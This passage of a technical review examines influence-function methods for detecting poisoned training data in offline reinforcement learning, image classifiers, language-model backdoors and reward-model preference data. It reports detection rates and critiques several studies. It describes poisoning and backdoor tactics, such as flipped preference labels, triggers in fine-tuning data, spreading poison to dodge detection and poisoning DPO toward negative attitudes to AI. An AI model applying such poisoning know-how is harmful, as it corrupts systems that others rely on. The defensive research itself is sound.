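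Offline training can involve a much longer chain. Suppose a log has a million transitions and training makes a million updates, each using 256 transitions. Each transition is then used 256 times on average throughout the run, and the full score has to include every use. Errors may build up over such a long chain. The error bound in *RL-IF* requires a learning rate that falls as the number of rounds grows, so it does not cover a long run at a constant rate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while many deep learning methods use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

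A value learner also needs a term that RL-IF does not have, to track its moving targets. Let Δ be the shift in the model and Δ̄ the shift in the delayed copy that supplies its targets. For records that do not end the episode, write Q̄′ for the copy's value at the next state. Differentiating the update gives

Δ_new = (I − ηK) Δ + ηγN Δ̄.

K is the average of ∇Q∇Qᵀ − δ∇²Q over the batch, which is the curvature with the targets held fixed. N is the average of ∇Q(∇Q̄′)ᵀ, which carries a change in one state's value to the states before it. Δ̄ must be updated whenever the copy is. With a fixed log, a record can't affect which data is collected later, but it can still affect later updates through the value targets.

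The two-state chain shows how slowly an effect can travel along this link. State A leads to state B, whose four rewards include a −7. Suppose the values have settled, the copy always matches the model, and every further update uses the whole log except the −7, with a learning rate of 1. After three updates, the estimated effect on B is 1.49, close to its limit of 1.5. The effect on A is only 0.43, about a third of its limit of 1.35, and reaches only 1.16 after ten updates. In a long chain of states, a score calculated over only a few updates could miss most of the damage that a false reward does to earlier states.

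### Switching off the networks that trained on a record

In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided tracking updates. They used soft actor-critic, which stores all its past experience and keeps training on it. Their agents still collected new data, but soft actor-critic is closer to offline learning than PPO is, because it learns from old records with moving value targets.

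The researchers built the policy and the value model from 20 small networks each and gave every group of records a random mask that switched off about half of the networks. Training on a group changed only the networks that its mask left on. To estimate the effect of deleting a group, they reversed its mask, leaving on only the networks that had never trained directly on those records, and measured how the agent performed. Because this needs no retraining, the estimates for Humanoid, a simulated human figure, took about a day, compared with a projected 462 days for retraining without each group.

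Each group held 5,000 consecutive records because a single record had a negligible effect. The method can therefore identify a bad period in the log, or perhaps a bad contributor with records grouped by source, but not a single false transition. It also requires assigning masks before training, so it cannot examine a model already trained without them.

The accuracy test covered the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. If the masks work, the networks that trained on a group should fit its records better than those that did not. For the value model, the estimates had the expected sign for more than 90% of the records on all four robots. For the policy, the figure was above 70% on Hopper, 80% on Walker2d and Ant, and 90% on Humanoid. Guessing would give 50%. This is a weak test because it checks only the sign of each record's effect on its own fit. Hiraoka and colleagues did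 not compare the sizes of the estimates with the results of retraining.

A false reward can also reach the networks that its mask switched off. Suppose the −7 in state B trains one set of networks. The record of A has a different mask, and typically about half of the networks it activates are also in that set. A's target then includes some of the damage to B's value, and training on A spreads it to all of A's active networks, including those that never trained on the −7. The theoretical argument for the method excludes this by assuming that each record dominates the networks it trains, which is hard to believe when hundreds of groups share 20 networks.

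### Deleting harmful experience

Hiraoka and colleagues next tried to repair agents that had learned badly. At regular intervals, they measured the agent's total reward with each group's mask reversed and kept the version that raised the reward most. In the two worst of ten runs on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average reward rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Rewards also rose on Walker2d. When they instead chose masks to make the value model more accurate, its relative error on Humanoid fell from about 30 to about 20 late in training.

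These gains may not come entirely from deleting harmful records. A run on Hopper had up to 125 groups, so the researchers could choose the best of up to 125 half-networks. One of them might well outperform a poor policy even if none of the records had done any harm. Comparing the result with the best of 125 random masks would have tested this, but the researchers report no such comparison. The search also needed up to three million extra simulator steps, which a hospital with only a log could not run.

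Some of the experiences that lowered the reward were accurate records of the robot stumbling or falling. Without them, a learner might have no evidence that a movement is dangerous. None of the records in the PPO filtering results were poisoned either, so every record that the filters dropped would count as a false alarm in a test of poison detection, even though dropping them helped the agent learn.

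Hiraoka and colleagues also ran one experiment with planted false rewards. In eight further control tasks, they gave the agent 5,000 records, halfway through training, whose rewards had been multiplied by −100. In seven of the tasks, these records strongly influenced how well the value model fit them, so a ranking by that measure would have drawn attention to them. But in the ranking by effect on the value model's accuracy, the false records scored as strongly beneficial. The researchers suggest that the false records interfered with learning from other experience, which then appeared harmful. Deleting the group that scored as most harmful reduced the value error in six of the tasks, but that group was presumably honest, and the false records remained in the data.

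Even the more encouraging ranking came from an easy test. The false rewards were a hundred times too large, and the 5,000 records arrived together, probably filling exactly one group. An attacker who spread them evenly over 200 groups would put only 25 in each, among 4,975 honest records. The experiment gives no precision or true positive rate for either arrangement.

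## Tracing poisoned training images from one wrong prediction

The control-task experiments lack detection rates, but *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them for image classifiers with planted poison. To use its method, a reviewer needs one test image that the network misclassifies because of the poison, such as a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign. The reviewer doesn't need to know the type of attack or have an example of a poisoned training image.

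### Scoring every training image twice

The reviewer pairs the misclassified image with the label that the network wrongly gave it, then estimates each training image's influence on the loss for that pair. Li and colleagues compute the scores with EK-FAC, which simplifies the curvature matrix layer by layer. A positive score means that removing the training image would raise the loss, so the image supports the wrong prediction. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which does not fit its results.)

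One could simply flag the images with the highest scores, which is how the experiments use EK-FAC as a baseline. Delta-Influence looks at how the scores change:

1. Edit the test image in an ordinary way, for example by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and give it a random new label.
2. Score every training image again for the edited pair.
3. Subtract each training image's original score from its new one.
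4. Repeat with other edits and labels, and flag the training images whose scores fall nearly every time.

The effect of the new label is easy to calculate for a simple classifier that chooses between "dog" and "bird". Let φ be an image's features and p the probability of "bird" that the classifier gives it. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1)φ if the label is "bird" and pφ if it is "dog". Changing the test image's label from "bird" to "dog" therefore adds its features, φ_test, to its gradient. If one ignores the Hessian, the score of a training image labelled "bird" changes by

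−(1 − p) φ·φ_test,

where p and φ belong to the training image. This is a fall if the two images have similar features. The score of a similar training image labelled "dog" rises, by p φ·φ_test.

Changing the label lowers the score of a poisoned image labelled "bird", but also the score of any genuine bird that resembles the test image. Label changes alone should therefore find most of the poison along with many clean images. In one attack on CIFAR10, they found 97.5% of the poison with 4.0% precision. Image edits alone found 68.9% with 14.4% precision, and the two together found 99.1% with 17.6% precision. The edits raise precision because a clean image's score tends to fall after some edits but not others.

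Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on a small validation set, balancing detection against false alarms. This requires some known poison, which a reviewer investigating a real attack would not have. But they report that counting any fall, however small, and allowing one exception generally works.

### Detection rates for three attacks

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks and two datasets of 50,000 training images, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Li and colleagues tested three attacks:

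- BadNet adds a small patch to the corner of some training images and changes their labels to a class that the attacker has chosen. The network then gives that label to test images with the patch.
- The frequency attack also changes labels, but its trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image.
- Witches' Brew adds a faint pattern to training images and leaves their labels correct. Its aim is to make the network misclassify one particular test image.

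The experiments used 500 poisoned images in CIFAR10, or 1%, and 125 in CIFAR100, except for BadNet, which needed 350 to work. Each entry in the table gives the true positive rate followed by the precision, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, frequency | 70.6%, 1.4% | 100%, 2.9% | 100%, 13.3% |
| CIFAR10, Witches' Brew | 49.8%, 1.0% | 17.4%, 0.8% | 19.4%, 3.3% |
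| CIFAR10, BadNet | 93.6%, 1.9% | 67.1%, 2.8% | 99.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR100, frequency | 96.8%, 0.5% | 96.8%, 0.9% | 100%, 2.9% |
| CIFAR100, Witches' Brew | 48.0%, 0.2% | 47.2%, 0.4% | 62.4%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 100%, 1.4% | 70.0%, 3.2% | 96.9%, 37.3% |

EK-FAC and Delta-Influence both found all 500 poisoned images in the CIFAR10 frequency attack, but EK-FAC would leave a reviewer far more images to check. Its precision was 2.9%, which means it flagged about 17,200 images, a third of the dataset, while Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800. Delta-Influence still flagged more than six clean images for every poisoned one, and more than thirty in the CIFAR100 frequency attack.

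TRAK's figures imply that it flagged about half of the training images in every setting. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR10, its precision was 1.0%, the same as choosing images at random, and EK-FAC did slightly worse.

A detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images found 93.6% of the Witches' Brew poison on CIFAR10 with a precision of 10.2%, an exception to Li and colleagues' claim that Delta-Influence consistently has the highest precision. However, the detector found only 3.2% of the poison in the frequency attack, and it relies on image properties that a log of states and rewards may not have.

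A reviewer could often recognise a flagged image from the frequency attack or BadNet as poisoned, because its label is wrong. Checking labels doesn't work for Witches' Brew, just as it didn't for Koh and Liang's altered dogs, so the reviewer has to delete every flagged image or none.

### Stopping an attack without finding all the poison

Li and colleagues deleted all the flagged images and retrained the network from scratch. They counted the attack as removed if fewer than 5% of the attacked test images still received the attacker's label. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six settings. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three each. Activation clustering checks whether the network's internal features split a class into two groups.

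The most surprising result was for the Witches' Brew attack. On CIFAR10, Delta-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, yet deleting the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. Deleting the other 403 poisoned images instead resulted in a success rate of 100%. On CIFAR100, deleting the flagged 62.4% of the poisoned images also stopped the attack, while deleting the remaining 37.6% had no effect.

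Finding every altered image is therefore a separate goal from finding the ones that do the damage. A developer who only wants a working network can stop after removing the damaging images. Someone who wants to know who tampered with the data still has 403 altered images to find, so a low true positive rate matters much more to them. Removing only some of the poisoned images works less well against other attacks. Li and colleagues report that the frequency attack persists unless nearly all of its poisoned images are removed.

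The comparison is not quite fair, though. At 3.3% precision, the flagged set on CIFAR10 contained about 2,800 clean images as well as the 97 poisoned ones, while the other deletion removed only poisoned images. Some of those clean images may also have supported the wrong prediction, so the experiment shows that the attack worked without the 403 images, but not that deleting the 97 alone would have stopped it. Witches' Brew also has one target image per attack, so with three runs the rates of 0% and 100% are probably based on very few predictions.

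Deleting clean images along with the poisoned ones lowered test accuracy. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 91.0% after deleting the flagged set and 92.2% after deleting only the 403 poisoned images. The loss was larger on Imagenette, a smaller set of higher-resolution photographs, where Li and colleagues poisoned up to 10% of the training images. Both EK-FAC and Delta-Influence removed BadNet there, but EK-FAC flagged so many clean images that accuracy was only 68.7%, compared with 79.7% for Delta-Influence.

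Starting from several wrong predictions can reduce false alarms. For BadNet on Imagenette, Delta-Influence's precision rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and hardly changed from five to ten. For the frequency attack, it rose only from 26% to 29%, even with ten images.

### Poison that the network has learned too well

EK-FAC's low precision may be due less to its approximation of the Hessian than to the gradients of the poisoned images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that gradient-based methods give low scores to any training record that the network fits well. Networks often fit poisoned records well because a trigger is easy to learn and the poisoned records reinforce one another.

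In the dog and bird classifier, suppose a poisoned image labelled "bird" has p = 0.999 and a clean one has p = 0.8. If their feature vectors are equally long, the clean image's gradient is 200 times as long as the poisoned image's (0.2 to 0.001). Even if the poisoned image is ten times as similar to the test image, the clean one gets a score twenty times as high.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with a task they designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always chose "airplane", so the 150 images together clearly determined the prediction. Yet none of the four influence methods tested consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential training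 images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the loss on the photographs.

To fix this, they divide each gradient by its length before computing the score, so that only its direction counts. In the example above, the poisoned image then scores ten times as high as the clean one. They measured the improvement with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all cut-offs. The AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about the share of poison in the data for a random one. Rescaling raised the AUPRC by a factor of up to 25 in the frog and airplane task. On published attacks, it improved methods that use only the final network by a factor of more than 600 in the best case.

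The most accurate version, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), applies the rescaling to TracIn, which adds up gradient products over checkpoints saved during training. Hammoudeh and Lowd used GAS to remove poison in rounds, retraining the network after each round and stopping once the chosen wrong prediction had disappeared. The amount of data deleted therefore depends on when that prediction is corrected. The table gives the average results.

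| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The text dataset had 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000, so these figures correspond to a precision of roughly 80%. That is far higher than in any of the Delta-Influence experiments, but the attacks and datasets were different, and GAS needs checkpoints from training. Because the procedure was certain to correct the chosen prediction, a better test is its effect on other inputs with the same trigger. On those inputs, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

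Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested GAS against an attacker who designs the poison to score low on it. In the image poisoning attack, this lowered the AUPRC only from 0.73 to 0.68. They expect the method to struggle when there are very few poisoned records, when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, or when the poisoned records influence the target no more than clean ones do.

Delta-Influence may avoid part of the problem without rescaling gradients. If it counts any fall in a score, however small, it can still flag a poisoned image with a tiny gradient.

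With logged rewards, rescaling can rank a record highly because it is rare, whether or not it is false. In the earlier example, a value model with a weak ridge penalty fits a lone false reward of −9 almost exactly. Rescaling raises that record's score from 0.009 to about 1, well above the 0.05 of each honest record of the other action. But an accurate reward would get the same score if it were the only record of its action, because rescaling discards the size of the error.

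### Choosing the prediction to explain

A reviewer who has found one poisoned record might want to use it to find the others. Li and colleagues tried this on the Witches' Brew attack, using a known poisoned training image as the attribution target instead of the misclassified test image. On CIFAR10, the method found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR100, it found 84.0%, more than it found using the test image, and stopped the attack.

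Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the poisoned images act together on the test image and may have little effect on one another. They accept that a training image can be a suitable target when the same trigger appears in training and in use, as with BadNet. But a reviewer usually can't know in advance whether an attack works this way, whereas the attack is known to have caused the wrong prediction.

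The details of the target matter too. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions and poisoned about a tenth of the examples so that a trigger in certain contexts led the model to a wrong answer. They also added harmless examples with the trigger in other contexts and the correct answer.

When the target was the model's raw score (logit) for the wrong answer to a triggered question, TracIn reached an AUPRC of 0.87, compared with about 0.10 for a random ranking. The AUPRC was 0.06 with the trigger and the correct answer, and 0.31 with the wrong answer but no trigger. TracIn therefore worked well only when the target included both the trigger and the wrong answer. The target also had to measure the right part of the output, as TracIn did no better than chance when the target was the loss on the model's explanation.

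Deleting the 500 examples ranked highest for the best target removed 84% of the poison. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 5%, about the same as after deleting all the poison. However, a good target did not make every method work well on every model. TRAK's AUPRC never exceeded 0.20 on Qwen3-8B, and TracIn's reached only 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also traces a language model's backdoor from a triggered prompt, in data where 5% of the examples are poisoned. Gradient-based methods did poorly, which the paper attributes to how similar the clean and poisoned examples are. A method that uses the model's internal representations had nearly 100% precision.

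### What a version for logged transitions would need

Nobody appears to have tested such a method on an offline log, so what follows is a proposal. The counterpart of a misclassified image would be a state in which the policy is known to choose a bad action. A natural attribution target is the value gap, which is the value of that action minus the value of the action the policy should have chosen.

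In the earlier example, an attacker changed five of ten rewards from 1 to −1. Suppose all ten were for giving a drug in some state, so the drug's estimated value is 0. The log also contains ten accurate rewards for giving fluids in that state, five of 0 and five of 0.6, so the estimated value of fluids is 0.3. The policy therefore chooses fluids, but a doctor recognises that the drug is better. The value gap is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

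As before, removing a false drug reward and removing an honest one have estimated effects of the same size, 0.1, but opposite signs. The reviewer can now use the doctor's judgement to decide which sign to look for, because removing a false reward narrows the gap. Removing a fluids reward of 0.6 narrows it by only 0.03. The five false rewards therefore rank first among the records that support the wrong choice, but accurate rewards of −1 would rank just as high.

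The example also has a counterpart to the Witches' Brew result. After the reviewer deletes three of the five false rewards, the policy chooses the drug again, even though the other two remain in the log and the drug's value is only 3/7 (about 0.43), far below 1.

The label change is harder to apply to offline reinforcement learning. Swapping drug and fluids in the value gap flips the sign of every score, which tells the reviewer nothing new. The reviewer could instead replace one of them with a third action, such as no treatment. Replacing fluids leaves the drug's value in the target, so the scores of the false drug rewards stay the same and the method misses them. Replacing the drug makes those scores fall from 0.1 to 0. Because an attacker could have raised the value of fluids instead, the reviewer would have to try both replacements. In a deep network, where all actions share parameters,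 the changes would be less clear-cut.

Editing the state is also riskier than editing an image. Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but changing a patient's blood pressure may change the correct treatment, so an expert would have to choose edits that leave the right action unchanged. The scores would also have to account for moving targets, as the fixed-point formula does, because the false reward may be in a later state.

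The reviewer also has to find a bad decision to start from. With a simulator, the reviewer can search for one. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to find sequences of an opponent's actions that make a backdoored policy earn low rewards. A hospital would more likely depend on a doctor who objects to a recommendation. Hammoudeh and Lowd rank test inputs by how far the most influential training records stand out from the rest, because an attacked prediction usually depends on an unusual number of highly influential records. This ranking identified the targets of three of their four attacks almost perfectly. Applied to a log, it might identify states worth showing to a doctor, though a state that depends on a few rare but accurate records could also rank high.

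The closest test in reinforcement learning comes from *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), an unreviewed preprint on a language model that learns online. The training method samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with higher rewards. After a short supervised warm-up, Nautiyal gave bonus rewards early in training to some responses that contained a nonsense word, so that the model would produce that word whenever a prompt contained a different nonsense word.

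GAS identified the rewarded responses with 38% to 42% precision, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no attribution target, gave 39% to 42%. Both rankings mostly separated the steps in which the model was learning from those in which it was not. Among the early steps in which the model was learning, neither did much better than chance. When each response was scored separately, the results changed with the random seed, and even with a new sample of responses from the same model. A test on logged transitions should therefore use several training runs and include gradient size as a baseline.

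Nautiyal found a consistent signal in the gradient of the nonsense word itself. The signal matched an attribution target built from the word's occurrences in the model's real responses, but not one made by inserting the word at the start of a reply. In one run, it pointed in the opposite direction from the inserted-word target. For logged data, this suggests building the target from the state in which the policy actually went wrong, not from one the reviewer made up.

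## Finding harmful comparisons in reward-model training data

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to give either one a score. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. They train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who can alter the log can poison it just by reversing some of the recorded choices.

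### How a reward model learns from choices

Let r(y) be the reward that the model gives to answer y. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer w to answer l depends only on the difference in reward:

p = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. If w is the recorded choice, training minimises the loss L = −log p. The derivative of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), so by the chain rule

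∇L = −(1 − p) v, with v = ∇r(w) − ∇r(l).

Training moves against the gradient, so the minus sign means training raises the reward of the recorded choice relative to the other answer. The factor 1 − p is close to 1 when the model predicts the other choice and close to 0 when it already predicts the recorded one.

A common attribution target is the average loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. For one trusted comparison, with probability pₜ and gradient difference vₜ, the estimated effect of removing a record is

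(1/n) (1 − pₜ)(1 − p) vₜᵀ H⁻¹ v.

A negative score means that removing the record would lower the loss on the trusted comparison, so the record is harmful. Reversing a record's choice turns v into −v, which flips the sign of its score.

Suppose a log holds 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer, and an attacker has reversed 30 of them. A reward model whose only parameter is the reward difference between the two answers gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7. Removing a reversed record changes the model's loss on a trusted comparison that favours the correct answer by an estimated −0.010, while removing an honest record changes it by an estimated +0.004. Refitting the model without the record gives the same values to three decimal places. The 30 reversed records therefore rank as the most harmful.

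### Reversed choices that the model has learned

As with poisoned images, a reversed comparison that the model has learned well can have a small influence score. The comparison's gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded choice. If p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, a hundredth of its maximum. Dividing each gradient by its length, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did, cancels the factor.

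The inverse Hessian can also partly offset the small gradient, because the curvature of the loss with respect to the reward difference, p(1 − p), shrinks along with the gradient. Suppose no other record affects this reward difference, and a ridge penalty of 0.0022 holds it at 4.6, so p = 0.99. The gradient then has size 0.01, and the curvature is 0.0099. The first-order estimate is that removing the record lowers the difference by 0.01/(0.0099 + 0.0022) = 0.83. The true fall is 4.6, but 0.83 is still much easier to notice than 0.01. Damping of 0.1 would cut the estimate to 0.09.

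### Why this is easier than value learning

Each comparison used to train a reward model has a fixed label, whereas removing a record from a value model's data changes the targets of other records. The ordinary influence function therefore applies to reward models, and the Hessian is symmetric. If the reward is linear in the parameters, the Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)vvᵀ, where p is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred and v is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. This matrix has no negative curvature, but it can have flat directions. For example, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison.

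Developers also tend to train only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used LoRA to train about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.12% of a one-billion-parameter language model. Training so few parameters keeps the memory and computation for conjugate gradients manageable.

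### Deleting the comparisons ranked most harmful

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used the TL;DR dataset, in which people chose between two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they kept about 8,500 pairs of mostly short summaries and discarded the original texts. The reward model therefore scored each summary without the original text, which must have limited what it could learn.

They used conjugate gradients to estimate each record's average influence on the loss for 100 validation comparisons. The method assumes that the curvature matrix stays fixed, but they recomputed it from a new random batch of 20 records at each step, so the scores may contain extra error. They then deleted the records ranked most harmful and retrained the reward model from its original starting point.

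Deleting 10% of the records gave the best result, raising test accuracy by 1.5% compared with training on all of them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this gain is not statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 comparisons, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also ranked the records by gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian. Deleting the records this method ranked most harmful did no better than deleting records at random. They suggest curvature matters for finding harmful records. However, they also found that the two rankings agreed strongly on which records were worst. If both methods deleted mostly the same records, noise may explain much of the difference in accuracy.

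Gradient similarity was better than influence estimates at finding helpful records. Deleting the 30% it ranked most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. An attacker who could delete records might therefore ruin a reward model without adding any false ones.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy, but they didn't know which of their own records were wrong, so they couldn't calculate a detection rate.

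### Detection rates for planted bias

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, deliberately introduced errors into a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. To imitate a labeller who favours long replies, they picked 20% of the comparisons and recorded the longer reply as the preferred one in each. This reversed 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

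In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, two language models rated each reply's sycophancy from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed a label when the chosen reply scored lower than the other by under 1.5 points, which affected 4.17% of the data.

The reward model was a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and each training comparison's influence was estimated on the loss for a set of trusted comparisons. The set for length bias contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter reply, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic reply.

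The table compares the influence ranking with four others. AUC is the probability that a reversed comparison ranks above an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. The "false alarms" columns show the share of unaltered comparisons that a reviewer would flag to find 80% of the reversed ones.

| Ranking | Length, AUC | Length, false alarms | Sycophancy, AUC | Sycophancy, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
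| Influence | 0.800 | 34% | 0.711 | 51% |
| Low predicted probability | 0.616 | 64% | 0.585 | 70% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 67% | 0.533 | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance from trusted data | 0.576 | 72% | 0.560 | 76% |
| Distance to nearest trusted examples | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |

Influence estimates clearly did best, but a reviewer would still have to read many comparisons. Finding 80% of the length-biased labels requires flagging about 5,500 comparisons, of which 787 are reversed, a precision of 14%. For sycophancy, the precision is about 6%, compared with 4% for choosing at random.

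Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful reply and compared their choices with the labels. At the same false-positive rate, influence estimates detected more of the reversed labels than either model. For length bias, the study did not test the obvious baseline of ranking comparisons by how much longer the preferred reply is. Every reversed label favours the longer reply, and the ranking needs no reward model.

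The researchers then applied the method to the original labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the replies without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the label in 47 of the 100 comparisons ranked as most harmful for length bias, and in 13 of 100 chosen at random. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. The ranking therefore finds real errors too, but the judges agreed with the label in more than a third of the top-ranked comparisons, so deleting all of them would remove good data.

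### How the trusted set affects the ranking

When Min and colleagues replaced the trusted set for length bias with comparisons in which people had preferred the longer reply, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, close to the 0.200 that reversing the original ranking would have given. The scores therefore seem to measure mainly whether a record favours long replies, and the trusted set determines whether that counts as harmful.

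Reversing the labels ranked most harmful had a similar effect. After the researchers reversed 9.84% of the labels and retrained the model, accuracy on comparisons favouring the shorter reply rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% with the original labels. Accuracy on those favouring the longer reply fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Across both sets combined, even the model trained on the original labels was right only 49% of the time. Either that model learned almost nothing about which replies people find helpful, or the published figures contain an error.

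The trusted set can be small. Fifty comparisons were enough to detect length bias about as well as the full set. But the trusted set should resemble the training data, because the AUC fell to 0.620 when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset.

Setting aside part of the log won't produce a trusted set if the log is poisoned. In the earlier example, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 because 70 of the 100 comparisons favour it. If a reviewer sets aside ten more from the same source, about three will also be reversed. Each of the seven honest ones has a gradient of −0.3v, and each of the three reversed ones has +0.7v, so the total is

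7 × (−0.3v) + 3 × 0.7v = 0.

Every record then gets a score of zero. If four of the ten were reversed, the honest training records would rank as harmful. Someone therefore has to check the trusted comparisons independently.

Even honest people may disagree about which answer is better. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 5,000 comparisons by their influence on 3,000 others from the same dataset, then continued training on each third of the ranking separately. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as reward-model training, but an answer's reward depends on how much more probable the language model has made it since training began.

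Training on the third of the comparisons ranked most harmful raised the loss on held-out comparisons. Training on the third ranked most helpful lowered the loss at first but later raised it, and only the middle third lowered it steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the validation comparisons are an imperfect guide to what people want. A reviewer should therefore not assume that records ranked helpful are safe.

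### Tests and defences from 2026

No published influence test on reward models appears to have used choices reversed by an attacker. The closest test from 2026 examined unintentional contamination. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model trained with DPO on 378,341 comparisons. The model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

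They collected 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour and paired a harmful reply to each with a harmless one. They used these pairs as the attribution target instead of a general set of good comparisons. They then ranked the training data in three ways. The first used gradients. The second compared the model's internal activations on the two replies in each record with its activations on the harmful and harmless pairs. The third used a language model to rate how toxic the replies were. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after retraining. Before any change to the data, it was 7.6%.

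| Ranking | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Deleting the 3,000 records ranked highest by gradients, under 1% of the data, halved the rate of harmful replies. Deleting 30,000 was much less effective, perhaps because the longer list included records that had taught the model to refuse. The study's error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Random deletion produced harmful reply rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so small differences between methods may be noise.

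In many of the top-ranked records, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. A reviewer can recognise that error by reading the record. Xiao and Aranguri also checked which of the 20 language models that wrote the replies appeared most often near the top. Deleting all data from the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to as little as 1.2%. A reviewer could similarly look for dishonest labellers by grouping records by who labelled them.

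In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the damage from deliberate attacks without trying to identify the reversed records. If p is the probability the model gives to the honest choice, the honest record has the gradient −(1 − p)v, for a vector v, and the reversed record has the gradient pv. Reversing a record therefore changes its gradient by v, whatever the model predicts. For the simple policies in their main analysis, v stays the same throughout training, so Yang and colleagues can delete the K records with the longest v before training starts, where K is the largest number of reversals they expect.

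This defence needs no trusted set, and its guarantee holds whichever K records the attacker reverses. But v has the same length whether or not a choice has been reversed, so the ranking cannot identify the false records. The defence also deletes honest records, and it works best when the attacker concentrates on records with a long v.

### How a policy can magnify a small reward error

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is an incomplete target because the reward model is meant for training a policy. That training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that answer.

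Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 replies. Every answer should get a reward of 0, and the reward model gets this right except for the bad answer, which reversed comparisons have taught it to give a reward of 2. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the bad answer's probability by exp(10), about 22,000, before normalization, and the trained policy gives that answer 96% of the time. With β = 1, the figure is only 0.7%. If the held-out comparisons use pairs of replies from the original model, only about 0.2% of them include the bad answer, so the error can lower measured accuracy by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

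Poison can also leave ordinary measurements looking normal when a developer trains the policy directly. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used for DPO favoured replies with a negative attitude to AI. The two models tested learned to favour the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned comparisons, and the attack succeeded more often on new prompts. Both still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

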